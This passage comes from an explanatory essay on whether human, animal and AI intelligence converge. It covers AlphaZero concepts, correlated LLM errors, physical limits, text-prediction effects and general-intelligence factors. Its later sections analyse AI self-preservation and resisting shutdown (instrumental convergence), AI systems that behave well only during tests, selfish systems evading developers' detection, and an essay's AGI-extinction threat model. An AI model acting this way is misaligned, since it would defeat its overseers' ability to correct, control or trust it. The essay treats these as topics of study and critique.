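They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity that was at least as strong at each step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones. If *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one, they wanted a vector *v* such that

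*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, with as few and as small non-zero entries as possible. Such a vector is a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

Many candidates were familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving a given concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, this training should improve its play more than training on random positions would. The earlier version had to agree with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time before training, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

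Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
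| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This trades nine points for six by the usual values, but the weakened king makes it worthwhile. The grandmasters knew every element of this plan but had not thought of combining them in that position.

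The study had only four players and few puzzles, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the solutions simply encouraged them to look for stranger moves. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no untaught group to rule out these explanations. If the gains are real, AlphaZero had found ideas that the best human players lacked but could learn from a few examples. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn, because the filters had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

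AlphaZero's mechanism is also less like a person's than its concepts are, because it examines far more positions than a person does. We can't learn about goals from this comparison, because AlphaZero's designers gave it the goal of winning.

The network also receives a separate grid for each kind of piece, so it never has to discover that the board contains pieces. Chess itself is a human invention. Players revised its rules over the centuries and presumably kept the ones that people found interesting, so the game was probably fitted to human minds in a way that water was never fitted to sharks and dolphins. Chess may therefore be an unusually favourable case for finding human concepts in a machine. A game with randomly generated rules might not have any useful concepts that a person could put into words.

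### When language models make the same mistake

AlphaZero shows that a system can reach some human concepts independently, but it doesn't show that LLMs did. The mistakes LLMs make provide some evidence about why they resemble one another. If a question has only one right answer, two models that both get it right will agree for that reason alone. If they give the same wrong answer, their agreement needs another explanation.

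*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. They agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

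Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. The published regression for the 71 models implies that two average models from different companies should agree on about 60% of their shared errors, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree on about 74%.

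Later work has found even higher agreement on a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their errors were clearly not independent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model.

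Shared training data is an obvious explanation for why models make the same mistakes. If a popular website gives the wrong date for a battle, every model that learned from it may repeat the error. Shared methods could have a similar effect by making models rely on the same shortcuts. One model from Google and another from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were connected. Agreement that far above the average is hard to explain without a common source.

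But some agreement has causes other than shared sources. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so half-informed readers would often choose the same one even if they had learned from different books. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline. An older test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did.

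When models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, it also helps to check the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that all answered correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. This should affect accurate models more, since faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and it may partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. I still think shared data and methods are the main explanation, but the agreement rates alone can't prove it.

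Shared errors also make LLMs more like one another, but not necessarily more like people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which LLMs' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. They also cite work showing that the code an LLM writes varies less than the code it learned from, and varies even less after training on human ratings. LLMs may therefore inherit traits from people but lose much of the variety among people.

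### Human writing also describes the world

A defender of convergence can reply that human text records facts about the world as well as human habits. People write that dropped cups break because dropped cups do break. A network that learns to predict such sentences learns something about cups, even though the information reached it through people. Similarly, someone who copies a map copies the mapmaker's errors but also the real layout of the streets.

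This reply is good for anything that an accurate description of the world must contain, but weaker where several descriptions would do equally well. When an LLM adds correctly and writes the answer in decimal digits, arithmetic determines the sum, but the use of decimal is a human convention that the LLM learned from us. Many human concepts may likewise be one workable choice among several, and an LLM would inherit our choice whether or not others were possible.

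The reply hardly applies to goals. Text records that people fear death and want to be admired, but an accurate model of the world can contain those facts without having either motive. When an LLM writes as though it had such motives, imitation is the simplest explanation. Human ratings add to the problem because they reward answers people like, which may not be the most accurate.

### An experiment without human examples

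A more decisive experiment would extend AlphaZero's approach from chess to general intelligence. Researchers would train agents in a simulated world with objects, other agents and many different tasks, but without human text, pictures or ratings. They would repeat the training with different network designs and random starts. Then they would probe the agents for human concepts such as number, cause and false belief, and search for concepts that people lack, as Schut and colleagues did.

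The simulated world should vary too. In one version, objects might merge whenever they touched, so putting two objects with two others would seldom leave four. If concepts follow the structure of the world, counting objects should be much less useful to agents trained there. If agents in a more ordinary world became very capable without developing our concepts, it would be much more likely that LLMs had copied those concepts from us.

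Researchers have run parts of this experiment, for example with AlphaZero. The artificial chasers described earlier came to represent the agents they pursued without any human examples, while most networks that learned to track their position in a simulated arena did so without developing grid cells. But each of these systems had a narrow task. In *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, Daley wonders how one could train a large enough network without human bias. Even in a simulation, people would choose the physics, the tasks and the design of the networks.

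A cheaper experiment would remove explicit discussion of one concept from an LLM's training text. Researchers could delete every such discussion of false belief, for example, and test whether the model still learned to predict what a mistaken person would do. The remaining text would include many stories about people looking for things in the wrong place, so success would show that the model had worked out the idea from behaviour instead of copying an explanation, although it would still have learned from human behaviour.

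## Do living things and machines face the same constraints?

A machine that learned nothing from people might still resemble them if it had to work within the same limits. Brains and computers both need energy, give off heat, and take time to pass signals, and neither can consider every possibility before it acts. If only a few designs work under such limits, evolution and engineering could arrive at the same ones independently.

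### What a long list of requirements does

According to the argument from many constraints, each requirement rules out some designs, so a system that must meet many requirements has fewer options than one that must meet few. Huh and colleagues applied this argument to training tasks and proposed it as one of three causes of convergence. The same reasoning should apply even more to general intelligence.

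If each requirement independently rules out half the designs, *k* requirements leave a share of 1/2ᵏ. Twenty requirements leave about one design in a million. But a tiny share can still contain a huge number of designs. A hundred such requirements would leave 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Requirements can also overlap. Requiring a car to reach 100 kilometres an hour rules out no more designs if it must already reach 150.

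The remaining designs may also be very different from one another. Suppose an animal has to store food for the winter. It can keep one large store or many small ones, guard its food or leave it unguarded, and have a large or small memory. Its coat can be brown or grey, so there are 16 possible designs.

| Requirement | What it rules out | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | 16 |
| Thieves must not take everything | A single store without a guard | 12 |
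| The animal must find its food again | Many stores with a small memory | 8 |
| It must not use too much energy | Guarding combined with a large memory | 4 |

The last four designs form two pairs. Animals in one pair guard a single store and have a small memory, while those in the other scatter their food, leave it unguarded and have a large memory. Within each pair, the animals differ only in coat colour. A lineage would have to change all three other features at once to get from one pair to the other, because changing one or two breaks a requirement. Such a change seldom evolves, so each pair has its own basin. Both strategies occur in real animals. The American red squirrel defends a large hoard of cones, while Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides seeds in thousands of places.

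If the animal also had to survive the loss of any one store, that requirement would remove one of the pairs and leave only the scatterers. A different requirement might remove both pairs. To tell whether a set of requirements leads to a single form, we therefore have to know what the requirements are and how the remaining designs are arranged, not just how many requirements there are.

### Limits on every physical agent

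Some requirements come from physics and apply to anything that computes. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whether the bit is in a neuron or a transistor. Today's chips release thousands of times more, so this minimum hardly affects their design. Removing the heat they produce is a much bigger problem. Data centres pump air or liquid past their chips, and blood cools the brain.

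Signals also take time to travel. The fastest human nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, while an optical fibre carries them at about 200 million. But computers also work faster, so the delay still matters. While a signal crosses 300 metres of fibre in a data centre, a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 3,000 cycles. Brains and computers both work better if the parts that exchange the most information are close together.

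Neither living things nor machines can search through every possible plan. If an agent has ten choices at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, which no physical computer could check one by one. If the agent can reach a useful subgoal every ten steps, it has to check only 10¹⁰ sequences for each of ten stages, or 10¹¹ in all. Every capable agent needs some shortcut, but it needn't be subgoals. AlphaZero relies on a learned estimate of who is winning, which lets it stop the search long before the end of the game.

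Uncertainty gives the clearest case of a shared solution. Suppose you judge the width of a block by sight, with a typical error of 1 centimetre, and by touch, with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives sight a weight of

(1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8,

and touch a weight of 0.2. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people combine sight and touch in nearly this way. Engineers had used the same rule since the 1960s in the Kalman filter, a method for tracking aircraft and spacecraft from unreliable measurements. Evolution and mathematics had therefore arrived at the same procedure, although a filter carries it out with explicit arithmetic and a brain presumably doesn't. This is convergence at the level of mechanisms if we count the procedure, but not if we count the machinery that performs it.

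### The limits that shaped human intelligence

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses constraints to explain why people and machines should differ. It argues that limits on time, computation and communication together define the problems human minds have to solve. Other animals have the same limits, but machines might not.

People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples. Early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even the longest life contains less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need inductive biases, tendencies to favour some conclusions over others before seeing the data. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied these biases through something like the early training of a neural network, so each person only has to do the last part of the learning.

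A machine can divide its learning in the same way, through a method called metalearning. An outer loop chooses a starting value *θ*, and an inner loop adjusts it for each task *t* by a small step:

*φ*ₜ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*).

*L*ₜ is the error on that task, ∇*L*ₜ is its slope and *α* sets the step size. The outer loop searches for the starting point with the lowest total error after the step. Suppose the right answer is 4 in one task and 6 in another, and one step covers half the remaining distance. A learner that starts at 0 reaches only 2 or 3, but one that starts at 5 reaches 4.5 or 5.5. In this comparison, evolution is the outer loop and a lifetime of learning is the inner one.

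Limited computation means that people have to economise on thought. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube typically completes one side first, and the fastest solvers use around 50 moves. Any position has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, but finding the shortest one takes far more computation than a person can do. Griffiths describes the general problem as choosing a computation *c* that maximises

(expected value of the action chosen after *c*) − cost(*c*).

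Another minute of thought is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than the minute costs.

One person can't copy the contents of their brain into another's. Griffiths attributes teaching, language and the slow accumulation of culture partly to this limit on communication. Machines that could merge their experience directly might not need any of them.

The argument still supports convergence when a machine has all three limits. The paper's example is a space probe that has to learn quickly, has little power and can exchange only slow, occasional messages with Earth. Such a probe might have a rather human kind of intelligence, whereas a system in a data centre might not.

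But machines have the same kinds of limits as people, though often at very different sizes. Griffiths is right that subgoals are unnecessary with enough computation, but no machine has enough for the 100-step problem above. Communication between AI systems is also limited in practice, since two copies of one model usually have to exchange written messages to work together.

### How large are the differences?

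Developers of the newest AI systems publish few of the relevant figures, so the best comparison is with a slightly older model. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1, an LLM with 405 billion weights, gives figures for its training data, hardware and memory. Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that human working memory holds about four items. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speakers of 17 languages all conveyed information at about 39 bits a second.

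| | A person | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime data | Less than a million hours of experience | About 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Power | About 20 watts for the brain | About 11 million watts in training, for up to 16,000 chips rated at 700 watts each |
| Working memory | About four items | Up to 128,000 tokens of text |
| Communication | About 39 bits a second in speech | Up to 400 billion bits a second between chips |
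| Copying | Impossible directly, and teaching takes years | About 16 seconds for all the weights over one such link |

Griffiths calculated that an earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from more words than a person could speak in 5,000 years without a break. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives about 200,000 years.

People also receive data other than words, however. A rough estimate from 2006 put the information flow from a human eye at ten million bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 70 terabytes from one eye, slightly more than Llama 3.1's training text at four bytes per token. Most of that visual information is repetitive, so the two totals are hard to compare. People learn language from far fewer words than language models do, but not necessarily from less data overall.

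The rows for power and working memory also need care. Training happens once, and eight chips rated at 5,600 watts in total can then run a compressed version of the model for many users. One of Cowan's items may be a whole familiar phrase or chess position, so four items can contain much more than four words. Even so, the differences are so large that a design one system needs may be pointless for the other. *Less is More* (2025) describes the brain's shortage of energy and working memory as a design principle that favours simple, economical codes. An LLM isn't under the same pressure, because it gets its speed from many processors working in parallel.

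### A training objective that left its mark

LLMs also have a constraint that no animal has, because their first and longest stage of training rewards them for predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that the problem a system developed to solve can explain its strengths and weaknesses. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, remember locations better than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on stored food. An LLM should likewise do best when the right answer is the kind of text it learned to predict, even if the task doesn't involve prediction.

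Their tests included the children's word game Pig Latin and a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Counting back 13 places decodes any message, whether it is a sensible sentence or a random string of words. But GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was much more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence.

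| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy in the more common case | Accuracy in the less common case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

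GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded one sentence correctly with the first shift, but with the second it produced a fluent but wrong sentence about an apocalypse. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31.

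The next generation of models made fewer of these errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been further trained with rewards for solving problems step by step. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But on the original tests it did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. The difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1-preview was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but wrote far more intermediate text when using the second letters.

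Later work found traces of the same pattern. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a cipher correctly but kept questioning its answer because it didn't make sense in English. It then failed to encode a text with a shift of three. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions improved cipher results most for uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around at the ends of the alphabet. These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 and o1-preview are old models and a system that can write and run a short program can decode any shift exactly.

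The errors show that two systems can have the same ability but use different mechanisms, much as a child's mistakes in addition reveal that the child is carrying digits. They partly resemble human errors, since people also remember a sentence more easily than the same words in random order. Doing better on a task because it is common is more distinctive of machines, since a person who can count back 13 letters can normally count back 12. The effects of text prediction seem to weaken as developers add other kinds of training, so they are evidence about how a system developed, not a permanent feature of machine intelligence.

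### Programs selected only for survival

Training usually compares a system's output with a target or a score, but natural selection has no such target. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to recreate selection without a target using small neural networks. Each network occupied one cell in a row of cells. At every time step, it had some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. The networks received no reward, but those that lived longer had more opportunities to replicate.

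In one experiment, a row of 32 cells held networks that had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a network died if its pole tilted too far. The first 200 networks survived for about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

Networks that played video games evolved some unusual strategies. In Pong, where a network died if it let the ball past, one network found a paddle position from which the computer opponent would return the ball to the same spot forever, so the network neither won nor lost. In Space Invaders, where the game ends after the last alien dies, a network destroyed all but one of the aliens and then dodged that one's shots.

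The experiment gives no reason to think that these networks represented survival or death. They behaved as though they wanted to stay alive because selection had favoured actions that happened to prolong the game. The experiment is also weak evidence of convergence. Schmidgall and Hays built in the ability to replicate, and they reported the first solution they obtained for each task, so we don't know how many different solutions further runs would have produced.

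*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested convergence more directly, using Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A program may copy itself to several places, overwrite memory with instructions that stop its opponents, or search for opponents before attacking. The 96 separate runs started from different programs written by people. In each round, an LLM proposed changes to programs, and selection kept the programs that did best against the champions of earlier rounds.

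Programs that evolved against a single opponent could, on average, beat or draw with only 27.9% of a large collection of human-written programs. Programs that evolved against a growing series of opponents were more general. The researchers described each program's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written opponents. They described its code by a list of numbers from a network that measures similarity between texts. Over the rounds, behaviour became more alike across the runs, but code did not.

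This looks like convergence in abilities without convergence in mechanisms, though Kumar and colleagues describe the effect as weak and visible only across many runs. Part of the effect may be automatic, because programs that beat every opponent would have nearly the same results however they worked. The same LLM also proposed all the changes, which could account for some of the similarity. A better test would use several sources of variation and compare the programs' strategies as well as their results.

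### Wild or domesticated machines?

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would make AI systems selfish. He wrote that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that companies and governments that hand more decisions to effective but ruthless systems may beat their rivals. He concluded that such systems will become more common, much as selfish behaviour is common among animals.

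Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wild animals compete for food and mates without anyone planning the outcome, so an animal that looks after its own interests usually leaves more offspring. Dog breeders have often bred the gentle dogs and prevented aggressive ones from reproducing. Dogs evolved under selection too, but many breeds became less aggressive.

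The comparison between AI development and animal breeding doesn't show that AI will be safe. As Boudry and Friederich point out, people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Developers also understand little of what happens inside a large neural network, but Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders produced tame animals without knowing how genes worked. Market competition doesn't have to reward danger, since airlines became much safer while competing for passengers who cared about crashes.

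The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose a selfish system leaves 1 + *s* times as many copies as its rivals, but developers detect and remove a share *d* of such systems in each generation. The selfish type spreads only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

If selfishness gives a system 10% more copies, developers can stop it from spreading by catching just over 9% of cases. If it doubles the number of copies, they have to catch more than half. These figures hold only if detection stays equally good, but selection would also favour selfish systems that are harder to detect.

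Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already before it had a reason to hide its selfishness. That is a fair objection to explaining the origin of selfishness by deception, but a filter could still fail without any intention to deceive, because systems that happen to behave well only during tests will pass. The comparison with dogs is therefore most reassuring for traits that developers can observe and want to remove. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that dangerous selfishness would be likely to evolve if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

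### Would machines need a different planet?

Selection might also make machines less like living things, because the two need different conditions. The online essay *The convergent dynamic we missed* calls this "substrate-needs convergence". It imagines an AGI that maintains itself, and so has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that produce its parts. Parts whose side effects help produce more such parts will tend to become more common, whether or not the AGI intends this. The essay argues that over time the machines will change their surroundings to suit themselves. Making chips requires melting silicon at more than 1,400°C, a temperature that would burn a human body, so the essay concludes that such an AGI would necessarily cause human extinction.

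The first part of this argument is reasonable. Machines that reproduced through their own factories would be selected for keeping those factories working, and might come to resemble one another more than they resembled animals. But their needs could differ from ours without conflicting with them. A furnace can melt silicon without heating the town outside, and people work comfortably in rooms full of computers. Anyone claiming that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable would need to show that they compete with us for the same land, energy or materials, or that their waste spreads too widely to contain.

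Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that an AGI could foresee harmful effects and plan around them. It could check its software for errors, or put most of its factories on other planets. The author replies that a method for correcting single bits of data can't catch every effect of a complicated industrial system, many of which nobody would think to measure. That is a good reason to doubt perfect control. But for the outcome to follow "necessarily", the uncontrolled effects would also have to accumulate in a direction that kills people, even when planners are trying to prevent it.

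### Is intelligence part of a cosmic life cycle?

The futurist John Smart expects a happier kind of convergence. In an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, he distinguishes evolution, which is experimental and hard to predict, from development, which follows a regular course, as when an embryo grows into an adult. Smart suggests that if the universe is itself a replicating system, intelligent life everywhere may pass through similar stages. He also expects networks of people and machines to become more ethical and empathetic as they become more complex.

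The comparison with an embryo doesn't support independent convergence. Embryos of one species develop alike because they inherit very similar genes, which selection has refined over many generations, so their similarity counts here as shared inheritance. For the universe to develop in the same sense, there would need to be many universes, a way for them to pass on their features, and a reason why some leave more descendants than others. We can observe only one universe, and Smart acknowledges that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

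His claim about ethics is easier to test. He relies on writers such as Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over human history. A commenter on the essay disputes this and suggests that inequality may have replaced some of the violence. Even if Pinker is right, human societies have traded, fought and exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so they are not independent cases. Ant colonies are a separate case of a complex social network, and some wage war on their neighbours. A proper test would measure complexity and ethical behaviour separately in many unrelated groups and see whether they rise together. It would also need AI systems that grew more capable without any training in how to behave, since such training might explain their good behaviour.

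### Why shared abilities need not bring shared goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A simple planner shows why. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × *U*(outcome),

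where *P* is its world model and *U* scores how much it wants each outcome. Take the lever that opens a door 30% of the time. An agent that scores an open door as 1 and a shut one as 0 should pull it, but if we swap the scores, the agent should leave it alone. The world model is the same in both cases, so convergence in abilities and representations doesn't force final goals to converge.

The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Training can produce knowledge and values together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that LLMs absorb the values of the people whose texts they learn from, because those values affect which words are likely to come next. For example, it claims that a text is practically certain not to continue with approval of killing innocent people. That is too strong, since a model writing a murderer's lines in a novel may well produce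 such a sentence. But the general point is plausible, so LLMs could inherit many human values even if intelligence itself favours none of them.

Intermediate goals are more likely to recur, because agents with different final goals can need the same things. A robot that delivers parcels and a robot that paints fences both need to recharge, and neither can finish its work if someone dismantles it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would therefore tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Boudry and Friederich distinguish this argument from Hendrycks's because it doesn't depend on natural selection.

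How strongly such goals recur depends on the circumstances. A robot with one parcel left to deliver may have no use for more power. If there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes, but a 20% chance that it will fail if it resists them, it does better not to resist. Agents with long, open-ended tasks and few penalties have more reason to seek resources and stay in operation. They could then behave much like the networks that kept one alien alive in Space Invaders, although they would be doing so to achieve some other goal, while the networks had inherited behaviour that kept them in the game.

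## Do people, animals and AI systems each show a single general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that one general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to every kind of mental performance. Researchers have since looked for and often found the same pattern in mice, birds, apes and language models. Minds that work in quite different ways can produce this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that people, animals and AI systems share the same kind of general ability. If they did, that would be a good reason to think that intelligence takes a single form.

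### How three tests produce one factor

Suppose that many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. We rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 1/√3. The variance of the sum is

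(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2,

because each of the three pairs counts twice. This first principal component therefore carries two thirds of the total variance.

For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share of variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Three unrelated tests would still give a third, and ten tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 55%, so the percentage means little unless we know the number of tests. The percentage also depends on the method. Strict factor analysis leaves out the variance specific to each test, so in the example its factor accounts for half of the variance instead of two thirds.

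The *g* factor is a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) say that it usually explains around 40% of the variance among people, and that it predicts school results, job performance and health better than more specific abilities do.

The *g* factor describes how the members of a group differ. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a feature of the population sampled and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. If fifty pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, took tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication, those that did badly on one test would do badly on the others. A single factor would then explain most of the differences in their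 scores, even though none of the calculators has general intelligence. Conversely, a group of equally capable people would show no *g* factor, however many things they could do.

### Three explanations of the same numbers

Spearman thought that each score combines *g* with an ability specific to that test. If the two parts vary equally and independently, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, as in the example.

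In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the pattern doesn't require a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them, so two tests correlate because their samples overlap. For example, suppose there are three unrelated abilities, *A*, *B* and *C*. The vocabulary test uses *A* and *B*, the arithmetic test uses *A* and *C*, and the puzzles use *B* and *C*. Any two tests then share one of their two abilities, which again gives a correlation of 0.5. The first component accounts for two thirds of the variance, although no ability is used in all three tests.

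Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen one another as a child develops. A child who reads well learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose that three abilities have unrelated limits *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃, and that each ability eventually settles at its own limit plus a fifth of the other two abilities:

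*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.2(*x*₂ + *x*₃),

and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃. Solving the three equations makes *x*₁ proportional to 4*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃. If the limits vary equally, the correlation between any two of the final abilities is 9/18, which is 0.5 once more.

The correlations are identical in all three cases, so analyzing them cannot show which explanation is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson and van der Maas accept that the pattern exists but deny that a single capacity causes it.

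The explanations make different predictions about development and training. If van der Maas is right, correlations should be weak in very young children, and teaching one skill should eventually improve others. In the small version of Thomson's scheme, training ability *A* would help with vocabulary and arithmetic but not with puzzles.

### Differences within a species and between species

Burkart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of general factor in animals. Within a species, *g* means that a mouse that learns a maze quickly also tends to learn quickly to tell smells apart. Between species, *G* means that species which do well on average at one kind of task also do well at others. Either can exist without the other. If large-brained species were better at everything, but all members of each species were alike, there would be a *G* and no *g*.

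The evidence within species is best for mice. Most studies give them at least five learning tasks, and the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance, much as in people. To test whether this factor simply reflected differences in health or fear, Louis Matzel and colleagues compared the learning scores of 43 mice with 21 other measures in 2006, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Fear, general activity and physical ability did not explain the factor. Mice with high scores did explore more, but a drug that reduces anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning.

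Training experiments provide more direct evidence of a cause. Exercising a mouse's working memory raised its general score, mainly by improving its attention. Something in the mouse therefore affects performance on many tasks, though Thomson could reply that attention is one of the small abilities in his theory and happens to be useful in most tests.

The results for chimpanzees are mixed. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of 15 tasks taken by 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no single factor in either group. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave a similar set of 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a single factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 53% of the variation in this factor, and their results remained stable when 86 of the chimpanzees retook the tests two years later. The two teams used different statistical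 methods. Herrmann's team grouped the tasks into domains in advance, and Burkart and colleagues note that this can change the result.

The children's results are more puzzling, since the *g* factor is well established in people. Perhaps their abilities had not yet had time to reinforce one another, as van der Maas would predict. The tests may also have been unsuitable. They included social tasks, which ordinary intelligence tests leave out, and scores on some tasks hardly varied.

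Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs and several bird species, often from very small samples. One study of 11 bowerbirds found a factor that explained 44% of the variance across six tasks, but a small sample can produce a large first component by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of nine AI models on six tests, so that no real relationship remained, the first component still explained more than 48% of the variance in one shuffle out of 20.

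*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* says that most bird species tested so far show a single general ability, as mice and people do. Song sparrows are the exception. Their scores gave two factors, possibly because each bird's performance varied a lot from year to year.

Comparisons between species often produce larger factors than comparisons within a species. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues collected reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, using tools, learning from one another, extracting hidden food and deceiving their companions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. An earlier analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues covered 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of laboratory test, and the great apes performed better than all the other groups.

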